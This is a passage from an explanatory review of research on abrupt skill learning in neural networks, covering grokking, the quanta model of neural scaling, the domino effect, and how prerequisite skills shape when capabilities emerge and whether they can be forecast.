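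For each task, Naidu and colleagues listed quantities that a standard algorithm would calculate along the way, such as the carry from one digit to the next when adding numbers. They then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read such a quantity from a network's internal numbers. The probes detected several of the quantities before the loss dropped. The researchers call these quiet features. In the addition task, the carry became readable first for the early digits. The quantities did not always appear in the order in which the algorithm would use them, and some pairs emerged together even though one depends on the other.

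Naidu and colleagues tested whether the networks used these features by removing the direction each probe had found and comparing the effect with that of removing a random direction.

| Task and feature | Loss before removal | Loss without the feature | Loss without a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition, carry | 0.0000000008 | 0.031 | 0.0000000008 |
| 16-bit addition, next digit of the first number | 0.0000000008 | 0.0000000007 | 0.0000000009 |
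| 32-bit addition, next digit of the first number | 0.0000000001 | 0.79 | 0.00004 |
| 16-bit multiplication, carry | 0.012 | 0.066 | 0.012 |
| Breadth-first search, queue of points to visit | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

Most of the features clearly mattered, but one had no effect in 16-bit addition and a large effect in 32-bit addition. Like the results of switching off attention heads, these results show that the finished networks relied on the features, but not that the features caused the drop. Many of the features also became harder to detect again in the models with the most compute, which may mean those models had found another way to represent the same information.

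Naidu and colleagues suggest that the features have little visible effect on performance because the tasks are nearly all-or-nothing, so getting some of the carries right still leaves errors in the answer. Researchers had to know the algorithm in advance to find these features, which makes them less useful as a warning for skills that nobody can break down this way.

### How grokking differs

Grokking also involves a long wait followed by a rapid improvement, but the wait comes after the network has fitted its training data. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small sets of algorithmic examples. The networks could go from chance to perfect performance on unseen examples long after they had overfitted the training set. Smaller training sets required more training before this happened.

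In most of the experiments described so far, the network saw new examples throughout, so it could not succeed by memorising, and its performance on training and test examples improved together. With sparse parity, test performance can also improve later than training performance. When Barak and colleagues reused a limited set of examples, their networks first memorised the answers and later found the relevant bits. With enough examples this delay disappeared, and with too few the networks never found the general rule.

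Grokking can also occur without several interdependent parts. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves, and induced it by adding irrelevant information to the inputs. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, trace it to the overall size of a network's weights, which may suit fitting the training data but not generalising. Using this idea, they induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on algorithmic data.

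A late jump in test performance is therefore weak evidence for the kind of plateau Saxe and colleagues described. Grokking is also a poor model for training on a constant supply of new text, though it could matter when developers train a model repeatedly on a small, specialised dataset.

### From training steps to model sizes

The growth equation describes one network over time. To predict a jump between finished models, we also need assumptions about how the plateau changes with model size and how long developers train each model.

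Suppose that the plateau lasts for the same number of training tokens at every model size. This has some support, since widening the network beyond a certain point did not speed up learning on sparse parity, and model size makes little difference to when induction heads form. Suppose also that a developer increases parameters and training tokens in the same proportion. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so it grows as the square of the number of tokens. A transition that spans a 1.9-fold increase in tokens then spans a 3.7-fold increase in compute, and one that spans a 1.4-fold increase in tokens spans a 1.9-fold increase in compute. Two models that differ tenfold in compute could easily fall on opposite sides of the transition.

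If larger models also need fewer tokens to get past the plateau, the transition happens over an even narrower range of model sizes. If even the smallest model gets past the plateau, as with induction heads, there is no jump between models.

Naidu and colleagues provide direct evidence that the transition seen within single training runs can also appear across networks. They saw it between networks of the same size trained on different amounts of data, and between the best networks at increasing compute budgets, where both size and data varied. For longer addition problems, the drop came at higher compute but had much the same shape. The largest-sum problem showed no clear plateau with lists of 8 numbers, but one appeared as the lists grew longer.

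These networks were small, and each learned only one task. A language model learns many things at once, and most of its training text is irrelevant to any particular skill. In the growth equation, if only one example in a thousand helped a skill and the rest had no effect on it, both the plateau and the climb would take a thousand times as long. The transition width would stay the same, but smaller models would be more likely to finish training before the transition.

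## If skills are learned one by one, why does average loss fall smoothly?

The parity and addition networks in the previous section each learned a single task, so sudden progress on that task showed up directly in the loss. A language model's loss averages over an enormous number of tasks, some far more common than others. If the model learns them at different times, it can learn each one abruptly while the average hardly changes. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) developed this idea into a theory, the quanta model, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* and used it to derive the power law for loss. The name refers to Max Planck's 1900 assumption that energy comes in discrete amounts.

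### Three hypotheses

A quantum is an indivisible piece of knowledge or skill, such as a single fact or the rule for continuing a numbered list. The model is based on three assumptions about quanta.

1. Predicting text requires many separate quanta. A network has either learned a given quantum or not, and its performance depends only on which ones it has learned.
2. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and a well-trained network learns the most useful ones first. Greater scale lets a network get further down the same list.
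3. The use frequencies of the quanta follow a power law. A quantum's use frequency is the share of training tokens whose prediction it improves.

If we number the quanta from most to least used, quantum k has the use frequency

p_k = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, which makes the frequencies add up to 1. For the language models discussed below, α is about 0.083. The most common quantum would then help to predict 8% of tokens, the thousandth about one token in 22,000, and the millionth one in 40 million.

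The frequencies add up to 1 because the simplest version of the model assigns each token to exactly one quantum. Michaud and colleagues call such a token monogenic, a term geneticists use for traits that depend on one gene, such as cystic fibrosis. Predicting a polygenic token depends on several quanta.

### From use frequencies to a power law

Suppose that learning a quantum reduces the average loss on the tokens that use it from b to a, and that a and b are the same for every quantum. A network that has learned the first n quanta has a loss of a on the tokens that use them and b on all the others. Its average loss is

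L_n = a + (b − a)(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …).

We can approximate the sum by the integral of k^−(α+1) from n to infinity, which is n^−α/α, divided by ζ(α+1). This gives

L_n − a ≈ (b − a) · n^−α / (αζ(α+1)).

The left-hand side is the excess loss, which a network could still remove by learning more quanta. It falls as a power law in the number of quanta learned.

With α = 0.083, a network that had learned a million quanta would predict about 70% of tokens as well as possible, and 30% of the original excess loss would remain. Its next quantum would affect one token in 40 million, so the network could go from no trace of that skill to mastery without a visible change in a plot of average loss. Average loss also falls very slowly, because so much of it comes from rare quanta. Halving the excess loss would take about 4,200 times as many quanta.

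The power law doesn't depend much on the assumption that every quantum improves predictions equally. Michaud and colleagues considered a network that guesses according to how common each answer is until it learns the relevant quantum, so its initial loss is higher for rare quanta. If learning a quantum brings that loss to zero, average loss follows a power law with a small logarithmic correction. If learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the correct answer by a fixed factor, average loss follows a power law plus a constant.

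### What each quantum costs

To connect the number of quanta to scale, Michaud and colleagues needed assumptions about the resources that each one takes.

They assumed that every quantum occupies the same number of parameters, c. A network with N parameters then has room for N/c quanta, and its excess loss is proportional to N^−α.

They assumed that a network trained repeatedly on a fixed dataset learns a quantum only if at least τ examples in the dataset use it. Among D examples, about D·p_k use quantum k, so the rarest quantum the network can learn is quantum n, where D·p_n = τ. This makes n proportional to (D/τ)^(1/(α+1)) and the excess loss proportional to D^(−α/(α+1)).

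If every example is new, the number of training steps can limit learning instead. Michaud and colleagues assumed that the time needed to learn a quantum is inversely proportional to how often it is used. If the first quantum takes T steps, quantum n takes T·n^(α+1). After S steps, the network has learned (S/T)^(1/(α+1)) quanta, so loss falls as a power law in steps with the same exponent as for data.

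*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, 2024) added a law for compute, defined as parameters multiplied by training time. The most efficient plan is to train just long enough to learn as many quanta as the network has room for. Learning n quanta then takes compute proportional to n · n^(α+1), or n^(α+2), and the excess loss is proportional to compute to the power −α/(α+2). When α is small, this plan increases parameters and training steps almost in proportion.

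With α = 0.083, the effect of a fourfold increase depends on the resource as follows.

| Resource multiplied by four | Number of quanta | Excess loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters, with unlimited training | 4 times as many | 11% lower |
| Training steps, with unlimited parameters | 3.6 times as many | 10% lower |
| Compute, divided in the most efficient way | 1.9 times as many | 5% lower |

After four times as many training steps, the network's excess loss would have fallen by only a tenth, but almost three quarters of its quanta would be new. If it started with a million quanta, it would have gained 2.6 million more, which together would improve the prediction of about 3% of tokens. A modest improvement in loss can therefore come with many new skills, if each is rare in the training text.

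### Five hundred parity tasks

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on data built to satisfy its assumptions. They combined 500 sparse parity tasks into one dataset. Each input had 500 "control" bits, exactly one of which was switched on to indicate the task, followed by 100 ordinary bits. Each task depended on its own set of three ordinary bits. Task frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4, so the most common task appeared about 6,000 times as often as the rarest.

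The networks had a single hidden layer with 10 to 500 neurons. On each task, the loss stayed level for a while and then dropped. The drops came at different times for different tasks, and the average loss fell smoothly. Networks with more neurons or more training examples solved more tasks, roughly in order of frequency. For a typical task, networks failed below a rough threshold number of neurons or examples and succeeded above it.

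Michaud and colleagues' experiment shows that many abrupt changes can produce a smooth power law in a real network, but the exponents didn't fully match the theory. They expected the time to learn a task to be proportional to p^−1, where p is the task's frequency, and found something closer to p^−0.81, so networks learned rare tasks sooner than predicted. The exponent for loss over training steps was 0.45 instead of the predicted 0.29. Faster learning of rare tasks alone would raise the predicted exponent only to about 0.35. Part of the remaining gap may come from the limited number of tasks, since loss falls faster than a power law when few are left to learn.

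The exponent for parameters was below α when α was small and above it when α was large, perhaps because a network's size affects how well training works as well as how much the network can hold. The exponent for data was higher than predicted when α was small. In that experiment, the researchers recorded each network's loss at its lowest point, but some networks learned more tasks after that. When the researchers included those tasks, the number of tasks learned grew with the amount of data about as predicted.

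### How wide is each step?

The quanta model assumes that a network has either learned a quantum or not, so it doesn't predict how wide the transition is. Nam and colleagues derived a width by combining the power law for how often quanta are used with the two-weight equation that Saxe and colleagues had solved.

They began with a simplified model that already contains a function for solving each parity task. All it has to learn is how strongly to use each function, and this strength is the product of two adjustable numbers. Since each example involves only one task, learning one has no effect on the others. If r is the strength of skill k as a fraction of its target, then

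r = 1 / (1 + (1/r₀ − 1) · e^(−2ηp_k·s·t)),

where r₀ is the starting value of r, η is the learning rate, s is the target strength and t is training time. If all skills start at the same strength, only p_k differs between them. They all follow the same S-shaped curve at speeds proportional to their use frequencies, with a transition width of about 1.9 if they start at a thousandth of their target.

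These transitions overlap. With α = 0.083, a network that had reached 90% of its target on quantum number 1 million would already be at 10% on quantum number 1.8 million. It would therefore be partway through learning hundreds of thousands of quanta at once, which smooths the average loss even more than the original model implies.

A real network takes time to discover which bits matter. Nam and colleagues accounted for this by adding a constant that slows learning in their model, and they fitted it to a two-layer network trained on one parity task. Without refitting the constant, they predicted when a network trained on five tasks would learn each one. They set α to 0.6, so the fifth task appeared about one-thirteenth as often as the first. All five skills began to appear close to the predicted times, but they took longer than predicted to reach full strength because each skill used several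 neurons, some of which learned more slowly than others. In a small transformer, the time at which each skill appeared also grew as k^(α+1), as the model predicts.

Nam and colleagues again used a single-task network to set one number each for data and model size. They estimated that a network needs about 800 examples and four hidden neurons to learn a task. The resulting formulas imply very different transition widths along the three axes.

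| What increases | Transition width in the model | Behaviour of real networks |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 1.9 for every skill | Appeared on time but finished late |
| Training examples | 5.2 for every skill | More abrupt than predicted for rare skills |
| Hidden neurons | 9 for the first skill, 1.2 for the fifth, close to 1 for much later ones | Matched on average, with large differences between runs |

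The width shrinks along the last axis because each skill needs a fixed number of neurons while the network keeps growing. The model assigns four neurons to each skill, starting with the most frequently used, so it learns the fifth skill between 16 and 20 neurons and the 500th between 1,996 and 2,000. A rare skill would therefore appear over a tiny relative increase in model size. Real networks sometimes assigned neurons to a rarer skill before a more common one, and Nam and colleagues suspect that the starting weights cause this. If so, the size at which a rare skill appears depends partly on the random seed, even if the step is steep.

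### Single tokens in real language models

Natural text doesn't come divided into labelled tasks, so Michaud and colleagues looked at individual tokens. They used seven Pythia models, with between 19 million and 6.4 billion parameters (not counting those that convert tokens to and from numbers), and recorded each model's loss on about 10 million tokens of text it had not trained on. Average loss in the six smaller models followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083, the value used for α above. The largest model did not fit the curve, and the researchers left it out of the estimate.

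If every token were monogenic and every quantum had the same effect, the losses on individual tokens would cluster around two values, one for tokens whose quantum the model had learned and one for the rest. The parity networks came close to this, though the Pythia models' losses were spread out. Most were near zero, and larger models had more such losses, but the average came mainly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, meaning that the model had given the correct token a probability between 1 in 32 and about 1 in 1,000.

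The loss dropped sharply between one model size and the next on some tokens, but on most it improved at several sizes. Within the theory, most tokens in natural text must therefore be polygenic, with different quanta contributing at different scales. The quanta model explains the variety of curves in BIG-bench in the same way. A task should improve gradually and score high on linearity if its quanta are spread widely along the list, and should score high on breakthroughness if it depends on one quantum or on several close together.

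For example, suppose a task depends equally on ten quanta. If their ranks are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1,000 and 1 million, performance improves in ten steps while the number of parameters grows a thousandfold. If the ranks all lie between 100,000 and 110,000, all ten steps happen within a 10% increase in parameters.

However, a sharp drop in loss on a single token is weak evidence of a discrete quantum. Neighbouring models in the Pythia series differ in size by a factor of 2.6 on average, so a drop that looks like a single step could be fairly gradual. There was also only one model of each size. As Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, a drop could be chance variation between training runs that would disappear when averaged over several seeds. They inspected a great many tokens, so some drops would look abrupt by chance.

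The Pythia models also test the predicted relationship between exponents. If α is 0.083, the loss should fall over training steps with an exponent of 0.077, but the measured exponents were between 0.037 and 0.06. The loss therefore fell more slowly than the theory predicts, whereas in the parity experiment it fell faster. Michaud and colleagues also compared exponents for parameters and data across earlier scaling studies, and judged the results too messy to support or contradict the model.

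### Looking for quanta in the gradients

A stronger test would identify the quanta in a language model and count how often it uses each one. Michaud and colleagues tried this by grouping tokens according to the parameters that affect their prediction. If a model predicts two tokens with the same mechanism, changing that mechanism's parameters should affect the loss on both tokens in similar ways, so their gradients should point in similar directions.

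They chose 10,000 tokens that the 19-million-parameter Pythia model had given a probability of at least 90%. They left out many tokens that the model could predict by copying from earlier in the text, because these were so common that they might have crowded out examples of other skills. They then calculated the gradient for each token, measured the angle between every pair of gradients, and used a standard algorithm to cluster the tokens by these angles.

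With 400 clusters, many were coherent. One contained the next item in sequences of numbers, which involved many different tokens. In most clusters the predicted token was always the same, but usually for a recognisable reason. For example, in a model trained on simple children's stories, one cluster consisted of commas after opening phrases such as "One day".

If these clusters correspond to quanta, their sizes should follow the same power law as the frequencies with which quanta are used. An α of 0.083 implies a slope of about −1.08 on a log-log plot of size against rank. The researchers repeated the clustering with different numbers of clusters and measured a slope of −1.24 along the upper edge of the resulting curves, from rank 100 to rank 1,000. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory.

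It doesn't support the theory strongly, though. A slope of −1.24 would mean an α of 0.24, so quadrupling the parameters would reduce the excess loss by 28% instead of 11%. The measurement can't distinguish between these values, so it can't confirm the link between quanta and the scaling law. The method was also inaccurate on the parity dataset, where Michaud and colleagues had set the slope to −1.4 but measured about −1.1. An error of the same size and direction in the language model would put its true slope near −1.5, much further from the prediction.

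### Forecasting from use frequency

Michaud and colleagues suggest that researchers could forecast a capability by estimating how often the skill would improve predictions in the training text. In the quanta model, that frequency determines the skill's place in the list, and its place determines the scale at which a network learns it.

The forecast needs at least one reference skill whose frequency and time of appearance are known. Suppose a second skill is equally difficult but appears in text a tenth as often. With α = 0.083, a network would need ten times as many training steps and 8.4 times as many parameters to learn it, or 84 times as much compute. A threefold error in the frequency would change the predicted compute about eightfold. If a developer's training compute quadrupled every year, the predicted date would be off by about a year and a half. The forecast could still help with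 planning, but it couldn't establish which of two successive models will have the skill.

A skill's frequency is hard to estimate because it depends on how many tokens the skill would help predict, which can be very different from how often the topic comes up. A dataset may mention encryption constantly yet contain few tokens that only a model able to break a cipher could predict. Researchers can measure the benefit directly by comparing a model that has the skill with one that lacks it, but to make a forecast they need the number before any model has the skill.

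Learning time also depends on how difficult a skill is, as well as how often it is used. All 500 tasks in the parity dataset had three relevant bits, so they were about equally hard. Barak and colleagues found that adding a relevant bit could make learning take many times longer. A common but difficult skill may therefore appear long after a rare and easy one, and a forecast would need estimates of both frequency and difficulty. Nam and colleagues made successful predictions without having to estimate either, since they had chosen the frequencies themselves and made the tasks equally hard.

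### Doubts about discreteness

Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete. Most of the loss curves they saw for individual tokens were gradual. The theory can explain this by assuming that many skills contribute to predicting each of these tokens, but they concede that a smooth underlying process might be a simpler explanation.

We can't determine from the power law for average loss whether networks learn skills suddenly and one by one. The derivation depends only on how much of the text still requires skills the network hasn't learned. Nam and colleagues obtained the same exponents for parameters, data and training time from skills that grow continuously. Other explanations of the power law involve no separate skills. Sharma and Kaplan, for example, derived it from how accurately a network of a given size can approximate a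 smooth function, which depends on the number of dimensions along which the data vary.

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* connects the two kinds of explanation using percolation theory, the study of how random links join things into clusters. In this account, a natural dataset is either mainly one connected, low-dimensional structure or many separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. Only data with separate clusters would produce quanta.

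The hypothesis is hard to refute because there is no reliable way to list the quanta. Michaud and colleagues describe their clustering method as neither very principled nor scalable. Without an independent count, a researcher can call a token monogenic when its curve is sharp and polygenic when it is smooth, so the hypothesis can fit any curve. The 2023 experiments therefore show that quanta could explain smooth scaling, but not that language models contain them.

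Michaud and colleagues also doubted that quanta are independent. If some quanta require others first, frequency of use alone would not determine the order in which networks learn them. Larger networks might even learn differently from smaller ones, rather than learning the same quanta and then more. The researchers noted that parameters and data separately limit the number of quanta in their model, whereas in practice a larger network learns more from the same data.

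### Scaling laws based on quanta

More recent work has addressed the interaction between parameters and data. Michaud returned to the theory in a 2026 essay, *On Neural Scaling and the Quanta Hypothesis*, and Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, used it to derive a scaling law for models that train repeatedly on a limited amount of text. They wrote the loss as

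L = E + (A/N + B/U^(1/(1+α)))^α,

where N is the number of parameters, U is the number of different tokens in the training set, and E, A, B and α are constants that they fitted to the results. The expression in brackets is the inverse of the number of quanta. If data are unlimited, the number of quanta grows in proportion to N, and if parameters are unlimited, it grows as U^(1/(1+α)), as in the original model. When both are limited, each affects how much the other helps.

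The standard scaling law, from the Chinchilla paper, instead adds separate terms for parameters and data, which implies that extra data reduce the loss by the same amount in a small network as in a large one. Xu and colleagues trained networks of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on 100 to 400 million unique tokens, and found that large networks benefited more from extra data. The quanta model offers a simple explanation: a network can learn rarer quanta from extra data only if it has room for them.

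Xu and colleagues compared four laws, including SoftQ, their own extension of the quanta law, and an earlier law for repeated data by Muennighoff and colleagues. SoftQ adds a constant that sets how sharply the limit on learning switches from parameters to data.

| Scaling law | Fitted constants | Typical error on all 20 results | Typical error when predicting the runs with the most data | Typical error on another group's results |
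|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 5 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.040 |
| Muennighoff | 7 | 0.023 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Quanta | 4 | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.024 |
| SoftQ | 5 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 0.008 |

The quanta law has the fewest constants and roughly half the error of the Chinchilla law, so the theory has produced a useful prediction about average loss. SoftQ improves considerably on the quanta law, which suggests that the original formula doesn't quite capture how the two limits combine. The networks were small by current standards. The comparison also used only average loss, so it provides no evidence about whether individual skills appear suddenly.

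A similar theory may help explain why some architectures learn faster than others. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model that replaces three quarters of a transformer's attention layers with recurrent layers, which update a running summary of the text. It matched a comparable transformer on a broad test of knowledge with 49% fewer training tokens. They argue that an architecture able to express more kinds of computation should learn more efficiently, even on tasks that don't require the additional kinds. According to Xu and colleagues, this theory has the same scaling properties as the quanta model.

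The new fits also show how uncertain α is. The data exponent in SoftQ is 0.125, which corresponds to an α of about 0.14 instead of 0.083. With the higher value, four times as many training steps would reduce the excess loss by 16% instead of 10%. The forecast of how much more compute is needed to learn a skill used a tenth as often would change much less, from 84 times to 75 times. Forecasting a particular skill therefore depends much more on estimating its frequency and difficulty accurately than on knowing α accurately.

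## Does a complex skill appear when its last prerequisite is learned?

The quanta model assumes that a network can learn each skill without the others, but many skills depend on earlier ones. A network that can't subtract will struggle with long division, however many examples it sees. Even if a complex skill is common in the training text, it may be delayed until the network learns a rare prerequisite, and could then appear soon afterward.

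### Waiting without depending

When a network learns one skill after another, that doesn't prove the second builds on the first. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a small network on two unrelated parity tasks, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, not the ten times as long it would have taken if learning time were inversely proportional to frequency. Rapid progress on it began only once the network had finished learning the common one. They call this the domino effect.

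They explain it with a geometry model, which treats the network's parameters as a point in a high-dimensional space and each skill as a direction in it. The level of a skill, s, is how far the point has moved in the skill's direction since training began. The loss is the sum of (1 − s)² over all skills, with each term weighted by the skill's frequency.

With plain gradient descent, skills whose directions are at right angles don't affect each other, and a skill half as common takes about twice as long to learn. But developers often use Adam, a training algorithm that adjusts the size of each parameter's step to the recent size of its gradient. In an extreme version of Adam, every parameter moves by the same amount, in a direction set by the sign of its gradient. The common skill determines almost all the signs, so the rare skill barely improves until the common one is learned. It then gets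 full-size steps. In simulations of two skills, the rare skill took about twice as long to learn as the common one, no matter how rare it was. Ordinary Adam's results fell between those of plain gradient descent and the extreme version.

Liu and colleagues also describe this competition with a simpler model, in which skills share a limited rate of learning. Each skill's share is proportional to its frequency multiplied by the fraction of it not yet learned. For a skill with frequency p, the fraction not yet learned is then C^p, where C is the same for every skill and falls from 1 towards 0 during training. When a network has learned 90% of one skill, it has learned 68% of a skill half as common, 21% of one a tenth as common and 2% of one a hundredth as common.

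A strict sequence therefore requires each skill to be far rarer than the one before it. The domino model describes this limiting case, in which the network learns one skill at a time and each takes equally long. The hundredth skill would go from 10% to 90% between 99.1 and 99.9 units of time, a transition width of about 1.01, compared with 1.9 for every skill in the model by Nam and colleagues. Language models probably don't meet this condition, because under a power law the 1,001st skill is almost exactly as common as the 1,000th.

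The domino and quanta models make the same predictions about parameters but different predictions about training steps. In both models, skill n is used with a frequency proportional to n^−(α+1).

| Model | Time to learn skill n | Exponent of loss for parameters | Exponent of loss for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quanta | Proportional to n^(α+1) | α | α/(α+1) |
| Domino | Proportional to n | α | α |

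For the original experiment with 500 parity tasks, the domino model predicts an exponent of 0.40 for steps, which is closer to the measured 0.45 than the quanta model's prediction is. The domino model also predicts that learning time grows as p^−0.71, which puts the measured relationship between the two models' predictions. When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with different settings for the Adam optimizer, the exponents changed. With the settings that worked best, the exponents tended to lie between the two models' predictions.

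Results from language models don't settle the question. For Pythia, both models' predictions for steps are too high, the domino model's slightly more so. For the Chinchilla models, the original analysis and a later reanalysis both found an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, but the exponent for data was 0.28 in the original and 0.37 in the reanalysis. If α is 0.34, the quanta model predicts a data exponent of 0.25 and the domino model predicts 0.34. The original estimate is therefore closer to the quanta model's prediction, and the reanalysis is closer to the domino model's.

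The geometry model has no simple formula for these exponents when there are more skills than dimensions, because the skills' directions then overlap. Learning one skill can help or harm another, and some skills get worse for a while as others improve. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 skills with frequencies proportional to 1/n, so α is 0 and the other two models predict an exponent of 0. The simulation gave an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, the same as in Chinchilla. This could be a coincidence, since the simulation had few skills and did not involve language.

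### Skills that build on other skills

To test for real dependence, Liu and colleagues trained a network on three equally common tasks with 32-bit strings. The tasks were to compute the parity of bits 1 and 2, the parity of bits 3 and 4, and the parity of all four. The network began to improve on the third task just after it reached perfect accuracy on the first two.

To test whether difficulty alone explained when the network learned the third task, the researchers replaced it with the parity of bits 5 to 8, which is equally hard but unrelated to the other tasks. The network learned this replacement much later than the original, so it must have learned the original using what it had learned about the first four bits. When the researchers added such dependencies to their simulations, the network could learn a common skill last. In a chain of three skills, it learned the rarest first because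 the other two depended on it.

Networks can fail to learn larger composite tasks unless the training data also contain the component tasks. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) used four tasks that each involved computing the parity of a different set of four bits in a 64-bit string, and a composite task that involved computing the parity of all 16 bits. They trained 40 networks on a mixture of all five tasks and 40 on the composite task alone. Within two billion examples, 27 of the networks trained on the mixture learned the composite task, most of them within 200 million, but none of the networks trained on the composite task alone did.

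The size of the search may explain why. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that already knows the four parts only has to find the parity of four values. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the parts and the second combines them. Networks with two hidden layers did learn the composite much faster than networks with one, and somewhat more often (27 of 40 runs compared with 19).

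But the networks with one hidden layer also benefited from seeing the parts, even though they had no second hidden layer in which to combine them. So some of the benefit must come from something else, perhaps from having already found which bits matter. The researchers call the task fairly contrived and point out that many narrow systems learn well from narrow data. Self-driving cars, for example, don't need to train on a broad collection of text.

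### Difficulty given what the network already knows

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, combine frequency and dependence in one formula. Suppose a fraction p of training examples require a skill, and each of those examples moves the network towards the skill by an average of s per unit of learning rate. With a learning rate of η, each training step then makes ηps of progress. If the skill requires total progress d, the time needed to learn it is

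T = d/(ηps), which is proportional to κ/p, where κ = d/s.

Here p is the skill's demand, meaning how often it is used across examples, and κ is its conditional complexity, which depends on what the network can already do. For example, computing x^8 from scratch is hard, but a network that can square a number only has to do so three times. The original quanta model in effect assumes that κ is the same for every skill.

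In their theory, a skill becomes learnable only when all of its prerequisites are in place, and the network then learns whichever available skill has the highest p/κ. (*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) uses a similar condition in a theory based on random graphs.) 

That theory also requires the network to have learned at least one concept associated with the skill.

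Minniti and colleagues tested the formula on parity tasks. In the first experiment, 64 independent tasks each depended on two bits, and each task's frequency was inversely proportional to its rank. The loss on each task dropped sharply, but the drops came at different times, so the drop in average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the drop for the median task. The network generally learned more common tasks first, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and learning time. In four repeats with other seeds or another assignment of frequencies, the correlation was between −0.63 and −0.77, so frequency explained much but not all of the order.

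They then arranged tasks in a hierarchy of parents and children. To answer a child task, the network had to combine the parent's answer with the parity of two more bits. They varied how often the child appeared relative to its parent and recorded which the network learned first.

| Frequency of child relative to parent | Pairs in which the network learned the child first |
|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 0 of 96 |
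| 2 times | 7 of 96 |
| 5 times | 73 of 96 |

A parent in this hierarchy is therefore not a strict prerequisite. If the child is common enough, the network can learn it directly. According to the formula, the network learns the child first when the child's advantage in frequency exceeds its disadvantage in complexity. The order usually switched somewhere between the child being twice and five times as frequent as its parent, so learning a typical child from scratch was probably two to five times as hard as learning its parent.

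In a deeper hierarchy of 60 tasks, each additional level increased learning time by only about 14% after adjusting for frequency. Minniti and colleagues therefore say that depth slows learning but doesn't block it, and they don't claim that the network reused the answers to parent tasks.

They also looked for quanta in a small transformer that learned to write numbers in English words. They described its training signal with 13 components, each either needed or not needed for a given prediction. These accounted for 45 to 53% of the variation in the signal, depending on the layer, compared with 75 to 79% for 13 components without that restriction. So even in this simple task, much of the learning wasn't well described as on-or-off skills. The researchers say it is unclear how well their theory applies to complex skills, which may develop gradually or combine many partly learned routines.

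### A staircase or a late jump

Whether a complex skill shows partial progress depends on how its parts combine. In another experiment by Minniti and colleagues, each of 32 tasks combined two yes-or-no values with the NAND operation, whose answer is "no" only if both values are "yes". Each task had one value of its own and shared the other with seven other tasks. On one task, the network learned the task's own value at step 750, and the loss fell to about half a bit. The loss stayed there until the network learned the shared value, more than 10,000 steps later.

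We would expect half a bit, because the answer is certainly "yes" if the known value is "no", and equally likely to be "yes" or "no" if the known value is "yes". With parity, however, knowing one of the two values doesn't help at all.

| What the network knows | NAND: loss | NAND: accuracy | Parity: loss | Parity: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither value | 0.81 bits | 75% | 1 bit | 50% |
| One value | 0.5 bits | 75% | 1 bit | 50% |
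| Both values | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |

The staircase for NAND appears in the loss but not in the accuracy. A network that knows neither value can score 75% by always answering "yes", and learning one value doesn't raise that score. An assessor who measured only accuracy would see a late jump in both cases. The staircase comes from a single training run.

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, worked out how much difference partial progress makes to learning time. They wrote each bit as +1 or −1, so that the parity of several bits is their product, and compared two functions of the same four bits:

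z₁ + z₁z₂ + z₁z₂z₃ + z₁z₂z₃z₄ and z₁z₂z₃z₄.

In the first function, each term adds one new bit to those before it. A network can find z₁ without the other bits, which makes z₂ easier to find, and so on. In the second, the network has to find all four bits at once. Abbe and colleagues define a function's leap as the largest number of new bits that any term adds when the terms are ordered to keep that number as small as possible. The leap is 1 for the first function and 4 for the second.

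They conjecture that a function with leap L takes about d^(L−1) training steps to learn, where d is the length of the input, or about d steps if L is 1. For 100-bit inputs, the first function would take 100 steps and the second a million, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Adding the term z₁z₂ to the second function would reduce its leap to 2 and its learning time to about 100 steps. They prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks learning a particular class of functions with a modified training procedure.

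Learning a complex skill can also involve several long plateaus. In one experiment, the target had terms of 1, 5, 9 and 14 bits, each containing the one before. The error fell in four steps, separated by plateaus whose length depended on how many new bits the next term added. *The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) had earlier proved that networks can learn efficiently when chains of simpler terms lead to the complex ones.

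These results support two opposite predictions. If the parts of a skill reduce the loss on their own, a network should learn them one after another and show partial progress. If the parts don't help until all are present, performance should stay at chance for a long time and then jump.

Waiting for a last prerequisite doesn't necessarily make a complex skill's rise much steeper. Suppose a complex skill works whenever all five of its parts work, and each part follows the S-shaped curve of the two-weight model, starting at a thousandth of its final strength. If the network has already learned four parts, the complex skill rises with the fifth, and the transition width is 1.9. If it learns all five at the same time, the width is about 1.4. Using the same conversion from tokens to compute as before, those widths correspond to 3.7-fold and 2.1-fold increases in compute.

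### The order in which language models learn

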